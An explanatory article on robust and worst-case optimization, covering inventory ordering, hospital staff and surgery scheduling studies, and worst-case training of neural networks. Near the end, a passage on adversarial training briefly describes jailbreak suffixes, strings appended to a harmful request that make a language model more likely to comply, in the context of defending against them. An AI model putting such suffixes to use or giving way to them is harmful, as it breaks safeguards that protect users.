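A robust order can be larger or smaller than one that assumes normally distributed demand. At a unit cost of $20, Scarf's worst case is a demand of 85 with 80% probability and 160 with 20% probability, and the robust order is slightly smaller. At $5, missed sales cost so much more than waste that the robust order is 13 units larger. The robust order becomes the larger one when the unit cost falls below about 12% of the price.

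In both cases the choice of rule hardly matters. Scarf's order raises the lowest expected profit by $3 or $13, but lowers expected profit by $4 or $22 if demand is normal. The choice matters much only when margins are very thin. If each unit costs $95, Scarf's rule orders nothing, because demand could be 0 with a probability of 8.3% and 109 otherwise and still have the same mean and standard deviation. Even the first unit would then sell only 91.7% of the time, too rarely to cover its cost.

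A shop could also arrive at Scarf's orders by assuming a distribution of demand, without any worst-case reasoning. Das, Dhara and Natarajan proved in 2021 that robust orders of this kind are optimal for a particular heavy-tailed distribution, under which extreme demand is much more common than under a normal distribution. For Scarf's rule, this is a rescaled Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, and the match holds except where the rule orders nothing.

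Scarf's rule ignores the shape of the demand distribution even when it is clear from the data. The 2024 survey *Robust Optimization Approaches in Inventory Management: Part A* describes this as a general weakness of robust models based on partial information. The second part of the project, a comparative study by Zhang, Turan and colleagues (2024), covers 28 papers, two of which show the benefit of using more information about demand. In one, adding a measure of asymmetry to the mean and standard deviation cut costs by up to 11% on real data. In the other, using a higher moment raised profits by up to 64% over Scarf's rule when demand was heavy-tailed and the shop wanted to meet all demand at least 97% of the time.

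### When robustness changes nothing

A Wasserstein set leaves the SAA order unchanged when demand has no known limit. For the coat retailer, who has seen demand of 80, 100 and 120, the worst case is higher demand, and a radius of 10 coats adds the same $600 to the expected cost of ordering 100, 110 or 120.

The same thing happens if the retailer maximizes profit, although the worst case is then low demand. At a price of $100 and a cost of $40, the radius of 10 lowers the expected profit of every order of 80 coats or more by $1,000. Orders below 80 lose a little less but still earn less than an order of 100, which remains the best.

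Zhang and colleagues report that Wasserstein orders had average and worst-case costs up to 30% lower than orders based on divergence sets. If demand had no upper limit in that test, the Wasserstein orders were the same as the SAA orders, and the result is stronger evidence that divergence sets perform poorly than that robustness helps.

The equivalence can also fail when demand has a known maximum or when the order depends on *features*, such as the weather or the day of the week. A shop that uses features has to learn how its order should vary with them, which makes overfitting much more of a risk. One robust rule that uses features limits how sharply the order can change with them, which is a form of regularization. Zhang and colleagues report that it outperformed random forests, nearest-neighbour methods and other non-robust alternatives, particularly in small samples.

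### How much data a shop needs

A year of weekly sales contains only 52 observations, and older data may describe a different market. Besbes and Mouchtaki (2021), in *How Big Should Your Data Really Be?*, calculated exactly how badly SAA can do with a given number of observations. Their measure is *relative regret*, the percentage by which a shop's expected cost exceeds that of a shop that knows the true distribution. They also found the ordering rule with the lowest possible worst-case relative regret. The table shows how many observations each method needs to keep its relative regret below a target under any distribution, when a missed sale costs nine times as much as an unsold unit.

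| Highest relative regret | 25% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 21 | 23 | 42 | 71 | 210 |
| Best worst-case rule | 14 | 19 | 25 | 50 | 161 |

The worst-case rule needs 17% to 40% less data than SAA. It guards against every possible distribution but remains sensible because regret compares the shop only with what it could have achieved under the same distribution. A shop that minimized its worst-case cost over the same distributions would ignore the data. The rule is a small correction to SAA. It sorts the past demands and orders a blend of two neighbouring values, whereas SAA orders a single value.

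Because SAA picks a single value, more data can make it worse. With nine observations and these costs, SAA orders the highest past demand, which covers new demand 90% of the time on average, the intended rate. With eleven, it orders the second-highest, which covers new demand only 83% of the time. If demand is uniformly distributed, the expected optimality gap is about 85% larger with eleven observations than with nine. The best worst-case rule can't get worse in this way, because it could ignore the extra observations.

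In simulations with a broad range of common distributions, Besbes and Mouchtaki found that their rule typically did as well as SAA or better. This is the strongest result for worst-case reasoning in the newsvendor problem, because the comparison is with SAA and the protection sacrifices almost no performance. The advantage fades as data accumulate, as Lam's theorem would suggest, and the two methods approach the same regret.

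When samples are small, a shop can also improve its order without optimizing for a worst case. Liyanage and Shanthikumar showed in 2005 that if demand follows an exponential distribution with an unknown mean, the shop can raise its expected profit by deliberately biasing its order. The shop has to know the type of distribution, which Besbes and Mouchtaki's rule does not require.

The amount of data also affects which robust method does best. In *A Distributionally Robust Optimization Approach to Quick Response Models under Demand Uncertainty*, a set based on moments did best with little data and fell behind SAA with more. The paper's main experiments use only ten observations. They model a manufacturer that buys raw material and makes some goods in advance, then makes more at extra cost once it knows the demand. The benchmark is a policy that assumes uniform demand regardless of the data.

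When demand was uniform, the Wasserstein policy earned about as much as the policy that assumed uniform demand, and the moment-based policy earned noticeably less. When demand followed a skewed distribution with a much lower mean, both robust policies earned up to 141% more than the policy that assumed uniform demand. Most of that gain probably comes from using the data at all. On the paper's scale, the uniform assumption implied a mean of 0.5, but the true mean was 0.29. The average of ten observations would typically have been within about 0.05 of the true mean, so any method that used the data would have detected the error.

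### Ordering over many periods

Most shops order repeatedly and carry unsold stock forward. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Inventory Theory* (Bertsimas and Thiele, 2006) applied the budget set to this problem. Each unit left over at the end of a period costs h, and each unit of demand that has to wait costs l. The set determines Dₜ, the largest amount by which total demand up to period t can differ from the forecast.

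Suppose the shop plans to have S more units than the forecast requires by period t. If total demand is as low as possible, it pays h(S + Dₜ) for leftover stock. If total demand is as high as possible, it pays l(Dₜ − S) for shortages. The larger of these costs is smallest when they are equal, which gives

S = Dₜ × (l − h)/(l + h).

The robust shop therefore orders exactly as a nominal shop would if demand in period t were certain to be

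forecast + (l − h)/(l + h) × (Dₜ − Dₜ₋₁).

For example, suppose the forecast is 100 units every week and can be off by up to 50 in any one week, and l is three times h. If the budget grows with the square root of the number of weeks, the altered demand for the first four weeks is 125, 110, 108 and 107. With a box set, it is 125 every week. If l equals h, the altered demand equals the forecast however large the set is, so robustness again changes nothing.

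This result makes the method easy to use, since the robust problem is no harder to solve than the nominal one. It also shows that the protection is a safety margin on the forecast. Shops have long kept safety stock, so a fair test would compare the robust policy with a nominal policy that has a tuned margin. Bertsimas and Thiele instead compared it with dynamic programming, which finds the best sequence of orders for a distribution that the user supplies. When that distribution was wrong, the robust policy cost up to 13% less. That is useful protection against a bad assumption, but it doesn't show that the worst-case calculation finds a better margin than tuning would.

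The calculation also overstates the worst-case cost. It adds up each week's worst cost separately, so it may treat the same week's demand as high in one calculation and low in another, although the shop will face only one sequence of demands. Bienstock and Özbay showed in 2008 how to find the single worst sequence, and later researchers developed faster approximations. In results collected by Zhang and colleagues, one of these approximations reduced the worst-case cost by up to 17% compared with Bertsimas and Thiele's method. With a small budget and ten periods, it also reduced the average cost by about 8%.

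The best robust method depends on the costs, so a shop that chose its method from an average ranking could easily choose the wrong one. Mamani, Nassiri and Wagner used a set, based on the central limit theorem, that limits how far total demand can stray. Their policy beat Bertsimas and Thiele's when l made up at least 75% of l + h. At 88% or more, it lost to another robust policy, in which orders respond to the demand seen so far.

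Zhang and colleagues ran no experiments, and they warn that the studies they review use different assumptions and that journals favour positive results. Most of the comparisons they describe are between robust methods, but a few are between robust and non-robust ones. In one, a robust plan for a production process that yields several products at once had a 12% to 38% higher probability of avoiding shortages than SAA, though stocking more would also raise that probability. In another, where demand clustered around several levels, the robust model's results ranged from 20% worse to 120% better than those of a model that assumed a single distribution. Zhang and colleagues also report a 111.62% reduction in maximum regret. Regret can't be negative, so it can't fall by more than 100%, and the figure was probably calculated as a share of the smaller value.

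### A test with data from a US retail chain

Worst-case planning can go wrong in a different way when a retailer divides stock among many shops. *An Optimistic-Robust Approach for Dynamic Positioning of Omnichannel Inventories* (Harsha, Subramanian and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three identical shops. Demand is between 0 and 3 units at each shop and between 1 and 6 in total. If the retailer puts 3 units in one shop, the worst case is that all the customers go to the other two, so the stock looks worthless.

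At a price of $160 and a cost of $40 per unit, the robust plan puts one unit in each shop. At least one unit is sure to sell, which guarantees a profit of $40. But if all the whole-number combinations of demand in the set are equally likely, this plan earns about $224 on average, while two units in each shop would earn about $312.

Harsha and colleagues call such cases *endogenous outliers*. The most damaging demand always falls where the stock isn't, so the worst case changes with how the stock is divided. They argue that a fixed uncertainty set therefore can't exclude these cases. In a chain with many shops, demand and stock are very unlikely to be mismatched everywhere at once.

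Their remedy is to plan for a mixture of the best and worst cases in the set. They prove that one solution is a weighted average of the plan that is optimal for the best case and the plan that is optimal for the worst case. In the example, the best-case plan puts 3 units in each of two shops and none in the third, so a mixture with 25% weight on the best case stocks 1.5, 1.5 and 0.75 units. The retailer has to solve only two problems and can then tune the weight on other data.

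The test used data from a US chain with over 150 shops and covered 23 best-selling jackets over a three-week sales peak. Any shop could fill online orders from its stock. The prices, shipping costs and demand forecasts came from real data, but the customers were simulated. The table compares the method with a simple rule that stocks each shop up to a target level and pools the stock for online orders across the network. The last column adds the value of unsold jackets, at cost, to the profit.

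| Method | Units bought | Units sold | Profit | Profit plus unsold stock at cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure robust | 12,205 | 9,253 | $328,000 | $560,000 |
| Mixture, 35% best case | 10,216 | 8,782 | $416,000 | $529,000 |
| Simple rule, wrong distribution | 12,706 | 9,846 | $376,000 | $597,000 |
| Simple rule, right distribution | 10,600 | 9,166 | $443,000 | $554,000 |

The mixture earned 27% more than pure robust optimization. For both methods, profit at the 5th percentile was about 3% below the average, so the mixture's bad outcomes were no worse relative to its average. Raising the weight on the best case from 25% to 50% lowered profit only slightly, from $411,000 to $407,000.

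The 27% gain comes almost entirely from buying 16% fewer jackets while selling only 5% fewer. As the last column shows, its size depends heavily on the assumption that jackets unsold after three weeks are worthless. If the chain could recover more than about three quarters of the cost of its leftovers, the pure robust plan would earn more than the mixture. The last column isn't a forecast, though, because each method might order differently if it accounted for the value of leftovers.

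The comparison favours the mixture in two other ways. Harsha and colleagues tried several weights for the mixture but only one uncertainty set, with limits at the 5th and 95th percentiles of demand. A smaller set might also have reduced the overbuying. They took those percentiles from the same Poisson distribution that generated the simulated customers, although they describe the mixture as free of assumptions about the distribution. The simple rule with the wrong distribution was set without that information. With the right distribution, the simple rule earned 6% more than the mixture.

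In separate tests of a single order, they tuned the weight on 80% of the simulated data and measured profit on the rest, which is fairer. When the chain started with no stock or average stock, the tuned mixture earned 1% to 33% more than a basic stock rule given the right distribution. When the chain started with too much stock, the mixture earned 1% to 6% less than that rule, and the pure robust plan earned 5% to 11% less.

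Harsha and colleagues at IBM designed and tested the method themselves, so an independent replication would be valuable. Their diagnosis of the problem is more convincing than the 27% figure because it follows from the structure of the model and doesn't depend on the simulation.

### What large retailers use

The best-known field results come from methods without a worst-case objective. At JD.com, a large Chinese online retailer, Qi, Shi and colleagues field-tested a neural network that turns data on past sales and delivery times directly into an order quantity. They trained it to imitate the orders that would have been best in hindsight. In *A Practical End-to-End Inventory Management Model with Deep Learning* (2023), they report lower holding and stockout costs than under the company's existing practice.

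Alibaba, another Chinese online retailer, has used deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which orders bring the best results on average. In a comparison published in 2023, the algorithm had fewer stockouts and lower stock levels than the company's human buyers. Neither study included a worst-case method, so we don't know how one would have performed.

No published field trial appears to have randomly assigned products or shops to either a worst-case ordering rule or a tuned non-robust one. The performance figures that Zhang and colleagues collected all come from computational experiments.

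## The record in scheduling and staffing

Two American hospital systems have used worst-case models to plan real working days. They report savings of 7% and 12%, but it is hard to say how much of the savings comes from planning for the worst case.

Schedules are a natural place for robust methods. A shop that runs out of coats loses some sales, whereas an operation that runs late also delays every later operation in the same room. Protection takes the form of slack, such as 20 spare minutes or one extra doctor, so a planner can see what it costs. Staff can also react on the day, by calling in a colleague or staying late. This is *recourse*, the ability to correct a decision after part of the uncertainty has resolved. A robust model with recourse solves

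min over x of max over u in U of min over y of cost(x, u, y),

where x is the plan, u is what happens (such as how long each operation takes), and y is the correction that staff make once they know u. A model without the last step has to cover the whole worst case in advance, which makes the plan more expensive. But recourse also repairs the mistakes of a nominal plan, so good recourse leaves less for worst-case planning to improve.

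### A buffer in a day of three operations

Suppose one operating room has three operations, each taking either 80 or 120 minutes, independently and with equal probability. A nominal planner assumes each will take the average of 100 minutes. She schedules them to start at minutes 0, 100 and 200 and books staff for 300 minutes. No operation can start early, because the patient and surgeon won't be ready before the planned time.

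If the first two operations take 120 minutes each, the third starts 40 minutes late. If they take 80 minutes each, the third still starts at minute 200, and the room stands empty for 20 minutes before each of the last two operations. Delays add up and most of the time saved is lost, so the day ends at minute 315 on average, not 300.

The table shows the average result of five plans in minutes, with costs of $10 per idle minute and $15 per minute of overtime.

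| Gap between planned starts | Staff booked for | Overtime | Idle time | Total waiting by patients | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 300 | 20 | 20 | 25 | $500 |
| 100 | 320 | 7.5 | 27.5 | 25 | $388 |
| 100 | 360 | 0 | 60 | 25 | $600 |
| 120 | 300 | 40 | 40 | 0 | $1,000 |
| 120 | 360 | 0 | 60 | 0 | $600 |

Booking staff for 320 minutes guards against one overrun (a budget set with a budget of 1). It adds 7.5 minutes of idle time, removes 12.5 minutes of overtime and cuts the cost by 22%. Guarding against three overruns at once removes all the overtime but costs more than no buffer. If the prices were swapped so that idle time cost more than overtime, the 320-minute booking would save only $12.50.

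A planner who minimized the average cost over the eight possible days would also book 320 minutes. The buffer does better than the nominal plan, but she can find it without a worst-case objective.

Adding buffers so that operations start 120 minutes apart eliminates waiting, but the day ends later, and overtime doubles if staff are still booked for 300 minutes. The fully cautious plan, last in the table, costs about $213 more than the cheapest plan and saves patients 25 minutes of waiting. It is worth choosing only if the hospital includes waiting in its objective and values each minute avoided at more than $8.50.

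### Operating rooms at UCLA

*Integrated Anesthesiologist and Room Scheduling for Surgeries* (Rath, Rajaram and Mahajan, 2017) describes a system that plans the next day's surgery at UCLA's Ronald Reagan Medical Center, which performs about 60 operations a day. The first stage of the model assigns each operation a room and an anesthesiologist and sets the order. In the second stage, operations start as earlier ones finish, and staff work overtime until they complete the list. The model minimizes the cost of the rooms and anesthesiologists plus the worst-case cost of overtime.

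The uncertainty set is a budget set, which gives each operation a range of possible lengths and limits how far the operations can overrun in total. Rath and his co-authors estimated the ranges from 25,700 past cases, holding back about a quarter to test the predictions. They used quantile regression, which predicts a chosen percentile instead of the average, and based the predictions on the surgeon's own estimate, the type of procedure, the surgeon's identity, and the patient's age and health. Each extra hour in the surgeon's estimate raised the predicted 10th percentile by about 6 minutes and the 90th by about 28, so operations with longer estimates got wider ranges. Calibration then set the percentiles that mark the ends of each range and the budget.

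The planners were sceptical at first, so the team ran the model alongside their usual method. The two produced the same plan on days with few operations, but the model did better on busy days. The planners could still adjust its plans, for example when a surgeon asked for a different start time.

*Integrated Anesthesiologist and Room Scheduling for Surgeries* reports that use of anesthesiologists rose by 3.5% and use of operating rooms by 3.8%. Average daily costs fell by about 7%, an estimated saving of $2.2 million a year.

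The UCLA model gives no weight to patients' waiting. In *Stochastic Optimization Approaches for an Operating Room and Anesthesiologist Scheduling Problem*, Tsang, Shehadeh and colleagues (2022) proved that, without a cost for waiting, it is always optimal to plan all of an anesthesiologist's operations for the start of the shift. When they ran the UCLA model on a small test case, it planned every operation for time zero, and simulated patients waited far longer than under the researchers' own schedules. UCLA's planners could correct such start times by hand, so real patients may not have waited this long. But the savings figures include only the costs that the hospital chose to count, so they leave out patients' waiting.

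### Eleven sites in Pittsburgh

Rath, Rajaram and colleagues (2026), in *Multilocation, Dynamic Staff Planning for a Healthcare System*, worked on a larger problem at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC). Its anesthesiology department staffs 11 sites with 84 anesthesiologists on an average day, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *A Major Medical Center Gets a Cheaper, Fairer Way to Assign Doctors*. About half of all surgeries in US hospitals are scheduled with less than three days' notice, but doctors need to know their duties weeks ahead.

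The model therefore works in three stages:

- Six weeks before the day, it assigns each anesthesiologist to a site or to an on-call pool.
- Three days before, when forecasts are better, it sends some of the pool to particular sites.
- On the day, the actual workload determines overtime and idle time.

Both the forecast number of surgeries and the total hours of anesthesia are uncertain. *Multilocation, Dynamic Staff Planning for a Healthcare System* describes uncertainty sets estimated from historical data and calibrated to balance average cost against caution. The model also follows rules about individual doctors, such as where each may work, and never puts anyone on call two days in a row.

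Daily overtime fell by nearly 13 hours and idle time by 14, according to INFORMS's *New Research Finds Data-Driven Staffing Model Delivers Major Cost Savings* (2026), a press release from the association that publishes the study's journal. That is about nine minutes of overtime and ten of idle time per anesthesiologist. The reductions were worth $8,382 a day, but extra on-call pay for UPMC's doctors took up almost three quarters of that, leaving a net saving of $2,199 a day, or about $800,000 a year.

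The 12% saving at UPMC and the 7% saving at UCLA evidently refer to different kinds of cost, so they do not show that UPMC's system worked better. If UPMC's $800,000 saving is 12% of the cost, the total is about $6.7 million a year, too little to cover the full pay of 84 anesthesiologists a day. The same calculation for UCLA gives about $31 million.

UCLA Anderson Review says UPMC calculated its savings by comparing the first few months of use in 2024 with prior years. At least one other change may have contributed to those savings. UPMC also chose to increase the number of anesthesiologists who work at several hospitals, and this flexibility reduces overtime and idle time under any planning method.

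### Where the savings came from

The baseline in both hospitals was existing practice, so the savings could have come from better predictions, from using an optimizer at all, from the on-call pool or from the worst-case objective. We therefore can't be sure that worst-case optimization produced them, though a hospital deciding whether to buy scheduling software may not care about the cause.

When Rath and colleagues reran the UCLA model with the surgeons' own estimates in place of the statistical predictions, 59% of the gain remained, so the other 41% came from better prediction. If the same split applies to the $2.2 million, scheduling accounts for about $1.3 million a year. That figure still combines the benefit of optimizing with any benefit of planning for the worst case. The model matched the planners on quiet days and beat them on busy ones. This suggests that much of the scheduling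 gain came from handling complicated days, which an ordinary optimizer could also do.

They also built a non-robust model for comparison. It uses SAA to minimize the average cost over 1,000 simulated days, with each operation's length drawn from a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of high values. This is a suitable kind of comparison, but the model uses less information than the robust one. Its distributions depend only on the type of procedure, whereas the robust model's ranges also reflect the surgeon, the patient and the surgeon's estimate. A difference in cost between the two would therefore not isolate the effect of the worst-case objective either.

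At UPMC, the on-call pool is the main alternative explanation. Suppose two hospitals share 20 anesthesiologists, and each needs either 9 or 11 on a given day, independently and with equal probability. If each hospital gets 10 in advance, it is always one short or one over, so together they average one missing doctor and one idle doctor a day. If each gets 9 and the other two doctors are on call for both hospitals, staffing exactly meets demand on half of all days. Two doctors are idle on a quarter of days and two are missing on another quarter, so both averages fall to 0.5.

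Pooling halves both problems on average, with the same number of doctors and no worst-case objective. It does not improve the worst case, in which both hospitals need 11 doctors and they are two short with or without the pool.

Two of the same researchers had already shown that an on-call system can save money without robust optimization. *Staff Planning for Hospitals with Implicit Cost Estimation and Stochastic Optimization* (Rath and Rajaram, 2022) uses an ordinary stochastic model, which minimizes average cost. Each month, a planner decides how many anesthesiologists will be on regular duty and who might be on call, and each day decides how many to call in for the next day. UCLA Anderson Review reports that in a demonstration at UCLA, this approach too could significantly reduce staffing costs.

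The rules for assigning duties also have a large effect on costs. UPMC assigns on-call duty in rotation, which the doctors see as fair. Dropping the rotation would have cut costs by a further 8.6% a year, compared with the 12% that the whole system saved.

A simple test could settle the question for UPMC. The researchers have published their code and data, so anyone could shrink the uncertainty sets to single forecasts, keep the stages, the pool and the rules the same, and compare costs on later days. The difference would measure what the worst-case objective adds. A version that minimizes average cost over past forecast errors would be a fairer baseline and harder to beat.

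### Stochastic and robust schedules compared

Tsang and colleagues compared models for surgery scheduling in this way, using public surgery data and data from a health system in New York. All the models covered the same decisions. Two used SAA, one to minimize average cost and the other to minimize CVaR. Two used DRO with the same objectives, optimizing for the worst case among all distributions with a given mean and range for each operation.

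They then simulated 10,000 days under each of several distributions. The table shows average waiting time followed by average overtime in the operating rooms, in minutes per day, for one of their larger test cases.

| Lengths of operations in the test | SAA | SAA with CVaR | DRO | DRO with CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as in planning | 346 / 79 | 181 / 77 | 2 / 215 | 0 / 147 |
| Uniform, same range | 267 / 41 | 142 / 51 | 0 / 221 | 0 / 151 |
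| Uniform, limits moved out by 25% | 1,093 / 412 | 669 / 331 | 381 / 437 | 336 / 352 |
| Uniform, limits moved out by 50% | 2,347 / 1,114 | 1,614 / 893 | 1,219 / 896 | 1,113 / 805 |

In the first two rows, DRO has the same effect as the wide gaps in the three-operation example. It almost eliminates waiting, but overtime is 1.9 to 4.3 times as high as under SAA with CVaR.

The DRO schedules also opened more operating rooms, so they cost more in total than the SAA schedules when the range stayed the same.

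DRO looks much better when the range widens. When the limits move out by 50%, DRO with CVaR has the least waiting and the least overtime. This is good evidence that a worst-case model can protect against a large shift, and that it can add protection beyond ordinary risk aversion. The case is less clear at 25%, where SAA with CVaR achieves more than half of the reduction in waiting without an ambiguity set and has slightly less overtime than either DRO schedule.

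The shifts also favour caution, because lowering the lower limit and raising the upper limit by the same percentage makes operations longer on average. An operation that takes between 60 and 180 minutes would take between 30 and 270 after a 50% change, and its average would rise from 120 to 150. Tsang and colleagues justify testing such changes with data from another hospital, where the limits moved by between −17% and +31% from year to year. The increase in the 25% test is within that range, but the increase in the 50% test is well beyond it.

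A case study compared four models for deciding how many heart operations to schedule in five rooms. Each operation takes 384 minutes on average, and each room is open for 480. When an operation earned $3,000, plain SAA scheduled two per room, which led to 1,227 minutes of overtime for the anesthesiologists. The other three models scheduled one per room, which led to 26 minutes. The hospital's staff preferred the lighter schedule, but SAA with CVaR produced the same schedule as DRO.

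Breuer and colleagues (2020) developed a robust model that plans operating rooms and staff together, and tested it with data from an academic medical center. Robustness raised costs by 6% but cut overtime by 68% and same-day schedule changes by 13%, according to the abstract reproduced in *Who is the Continuing Care Planner in the Operating Room* (2022).

A railway timetable with no slack is the fastest only if every train runs on time. *Finding Robust Periodic Timetables by Integrating Delay Management* (2019) compared a nominal timetable with two robust ones on three test networks. On all three, the nominal timetable had the shortest planned travel times but the longest travel times once trains were late, even after the operator had adjusted the service in response. However, the test delays appear to be modelled on the small delays in the uncertainty set, as the stray loads were in the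 bracket example.

### A test on recorded hospital stays

In *Surgical Scheduling via Optimization and Machine Learning with Long-Tailed Data* (2022), Shi, Mahdian and colleagues used recorded outcomes instead of simulated ones. They worked with a children's heart center with a 26-bed intensive care unit. When the unit fills up, the hospital cancels operations. The planner schedules each operation without knowing how long the child will need a bed afterwards, and a few children stay far longer than predicted.

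They fitted their predictions to data from 2014 to 2018 and then replayed the 18 months from September 2018, using the actual arrivals and lengths of stay. Success meant having fewer crowded days than the hospital's paper-based system without making patients wait longer for surgery. They compared four approaches:

- The nominal model, which took each predicted stay as exactly right, failed.
- The standard stochastic model, which sampled stays from past prediction errors, also failed.
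- The robust model, which used a budget set for the stays, succeeded with some settings.
- A conservative stochastic model did best. It sampled stays in the same way as the standard one but never let a stay be shorter than predicted.

If the predicted stay is five days, for instance, the standard model might sample stays of 3, 6 and 20 days, and the conservative model would raise the 3 to 5. This small pessimistic adjustment did better than a full worst-case calculation. One likely reason is that the conservative model could still sample the very long stays that cause most of the problems, while the robust set excluded them because it stopped at the 80th percentile of the prediction errors.

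The standard model's failure is weaker evidence against stochastic planning than it seems, because Shi and colleagues gave the model only ten samples per decision to save computing time. For 60% of patients, none of the ten samples would include the kind of long stay that occurs once in 20 cases. However, the conservative model succeeded with the same limit.

The robust model's success is also less certain than it looks. It improved on both measures in four of the 12 combinations of settings that Shi and colleagues report, and they chose its settings based on results from the test period. A hospital choosing settings in advance might well have picked a combination that did not improve on both. They also used prediction errors from the test period to build the distributions for the stochastic and robust models, which they acknowledge is not ideal. They describe the robust model as slow and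 difficult to tune, and found that its performance varied drastically with the settings.

Shi and colleagues are cautious about the whole field, pointing out that most earlier successes came from synthetic data with well-behaved distributions and that few hospitals have put such models into use. One earlier robust model assumed that a stay could exceed its expected length by at most four days. The same concern applies to Tsang and colleagues' comparison, because their simulated operations follow smooth distributions within fixed limits. Shi and colleagues also tested their own schedules only in simulation, and they expect that any hospital would have to adapt the method to its own patients.

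They also calculated the schedule a planner could make by knowing the length of every stay in advance. It greatly reduced both crowding and waiting, and even the conservative model fell well short of it. Better predictions would help a great deal in this hospital, as at UCLA, but the machine-learning models predicted long stays poorly, even with detailed information about each patient.

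## How worst-case training is applied to neural networks and language models

A neural network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output. In training, the weights θ are the decision, like the shop's order or the hospital's schedule. The unknown is an example z, and the cost is the loss ℓ(θ; z), which measures how badly the network handles it.

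Standard training is empirical optimization, which machine-learning papers call empirical risk minimization (ERM). It minimizes the average loss over the training examples. At each of many steps, the computer takes a small batch of examples, finds the gradient of their average loss (the direction of weight change that raises the loss fastest) and moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction.

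Worst-case training adds a maximum to this objective. The methods form four main families, which differ in what the maximum ranges over.

| The worst case ranges over | Objective | What happens before each update |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of data | min over θ of max over groups g of the average loss on g | groups with high losses get a larger share of the training |
| Distributions near the training data | min over θ of max over Q near the data of E_Q[ℓ(θ; z)] | examples with high losses get a larger share, or the loss gains a penalty |
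| Inputs or activations | min over θ of the average of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; z + δ) | a search finds a damaging change δ to each example |
| Weights | min over θ of max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of the average loss at θ + v | a search finds a damaging change v to the network |

### Groups of data

Suppose a network has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and most of the waterbirds in its training photographs are in front of water. The network can get a low average loss by using the background, but it will then fail on waterbirds photographed on land. Group DRO divides the photographs into four groups, one for each combination of bird and background, and minimizes the average loss on whichever group has the highest.

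This is DRO with an ambiguity set that contains every mixture of the groups. The expected loss on a mixture is an average of the group losses, so it can't exceed the highest of them, and the worst mixture is the worst group alone. The set is wide enough to include a world in which every bird is a waterbird on land, but it excludes any change within a group, such as a different mix of species.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, gave each group a share of the training and updated the shares as they went along:

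1. Pick a group at random, draw an example from it and compute the loss.
2. Multiply the group's share by exp(η × loss), where η is a small step size, and rescale all the shares so that they add up to 1.
3. Move the weights against the gradient of the loss, by an amount proportional to the group's share.

If two groups start with equal shares, their losses stay at 0.2 and 1.2, and η is 0.1, the share of the group with the higher loss reaches 88% after 20 updates for each group. An earlier algorithm picked the group with the highest average loss at each step, but Sagawa and colleagues found that it was sometimes unstable. Their own algorithm takes less than 5% longer than standard training.

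### Distributions near the training data

A divergence ball needs no group labels, because it changes how much each individual example counts. With n examples, each has a share pᵢ = 1/n in standard training. For a Kullback–Leibler (KL) ball, the worst-case shares qᵢ solve

max over q of Σ qᵢℓᵢ − τ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ).

The second sum is the KL divergence from the data. The number τ, called the temperature, is the price of moving away from the data, and a larger radius corresponds to a lower temperature. Since the shares must add up to 1, the solution satisfies

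ℓᵢ − τ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) − τ − ν = 0,

where ν is the same for every example. So ln(qᵢ/pᵢ) equals ℓᵢ/τ plus a constant, which gives

qᵢ = pᵢ exp(ℓᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/τ).

Substituting the shares back into the problem replaces the maximum with a formula, so training no longer requires a search for the worst distribution. The new objective, minimized over θ, is τ ln Σ pᵢ exp(ℓᵢ/τ).

The table shows this calculation for four examples at a temperature of 1. The exponentials sum to 11.92, and dividing each one by that sum gives the example's worst-case share.

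| Loss | exp(loss) | Share in standard training | Worst-case share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.22 | 25% | 10.2% |
| 0.4 | 1.49 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 0.6 | 1.82 | 25% | 15.3% |
| 2.0 | 7.39 | 25% | 62.0% |

The new shares raise the average loss from 0.80 to 1.40. Their KL divergence from the data is 0.31, so they are also the worst case within a KL ball of radius 0.31 around the data. The hardest example would get a share of 28% at a temperature of 10 and 99.9% at 0.2.

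The last example gets 62% of the training whether its loss is high because it is rare and important or because someone labelled it wrongly. If wrong labels are the main concern, distributionally optimistic optimization makes more sense. It weights examples by exp(−loss) instead, which would cut the last example's share to 6%.

Sahu and Wells (2026) derive language model training steps for other balls in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*. With a chi-squared ball, the shares rise linearly with the loss instead of exponentially, and finding them takes a search over a single number. If the penalty matches the KL penalty for small changes, the four examples would get 10%, 15%, 20% and 55%. With a Wasserstein ball, the training step adds a penalty on how steeply the loss rises as the input changes. Words can't change by a small amount, so for a language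 model the slope has to be measured against changes in the lists of numbers that represent the words inside the network.

A method can use distances between distributions without being robust in this sense. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) chooses shares that move the fine-tuning data closer to a small trusted dataset and further from a harmful one. It measures both distances by optimal transport, the idea behind Wasserstein distance. The method has no inner maximum, so its results are not evidence for or against worst-case training.

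### Perturbed inputs and activations

Adversarial training started with the discovery that a change too small for people to notice can make an image classifier fail. Suppose a simple classifier adds up 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each pixel by 0.01 in its most damaging direction moves the total by 1, while choosing the directions at random typically moves it by only 0.01. The first change is the worst case of the box set from the ship example, except that here an attacker can produce it deliberately.

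In the standard version, which Aleksander Madry and colleagues set out in 2017, the computer alters each image in several small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss, and keeps the total change within ε. It then updates the weights using the altered images. With ten steps per update, training takes about eleven times as much computation as usual. The limit ε applies to each example separately, whereas a Wasserstein ball limits only the average change and so allows a very large change to a few examples.

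For a language model, the altered input might be a harmful request followed by a string of characters that makes the model more likely to comply. Finding such strings is slow because the computer has to try out discrete pieces of text. Altering the activations, the numbers the network computes between its layers, takes less computation because they can change smoothly. But the altered activations may not correspond to any text a user could type, and some real attacks may lie outside the radius.

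These searches find a damaging change, but not necessarily the most damaging one. The loss they reach is therefore a lower bound on the worst case and can't serve as a certificate. Group DRO and the KL ball don't have this problem, because their worst case can be calculated exactly for the training data.

### Perturbed weights

Sharpness-aware training guards against small changes to the network's own weights. For an average loss L, each update requires two gradients:

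v = ρ × ∇L(θ) / ‖∇L(θ)‖

new θ = θ − η × ∇L(θ + v).

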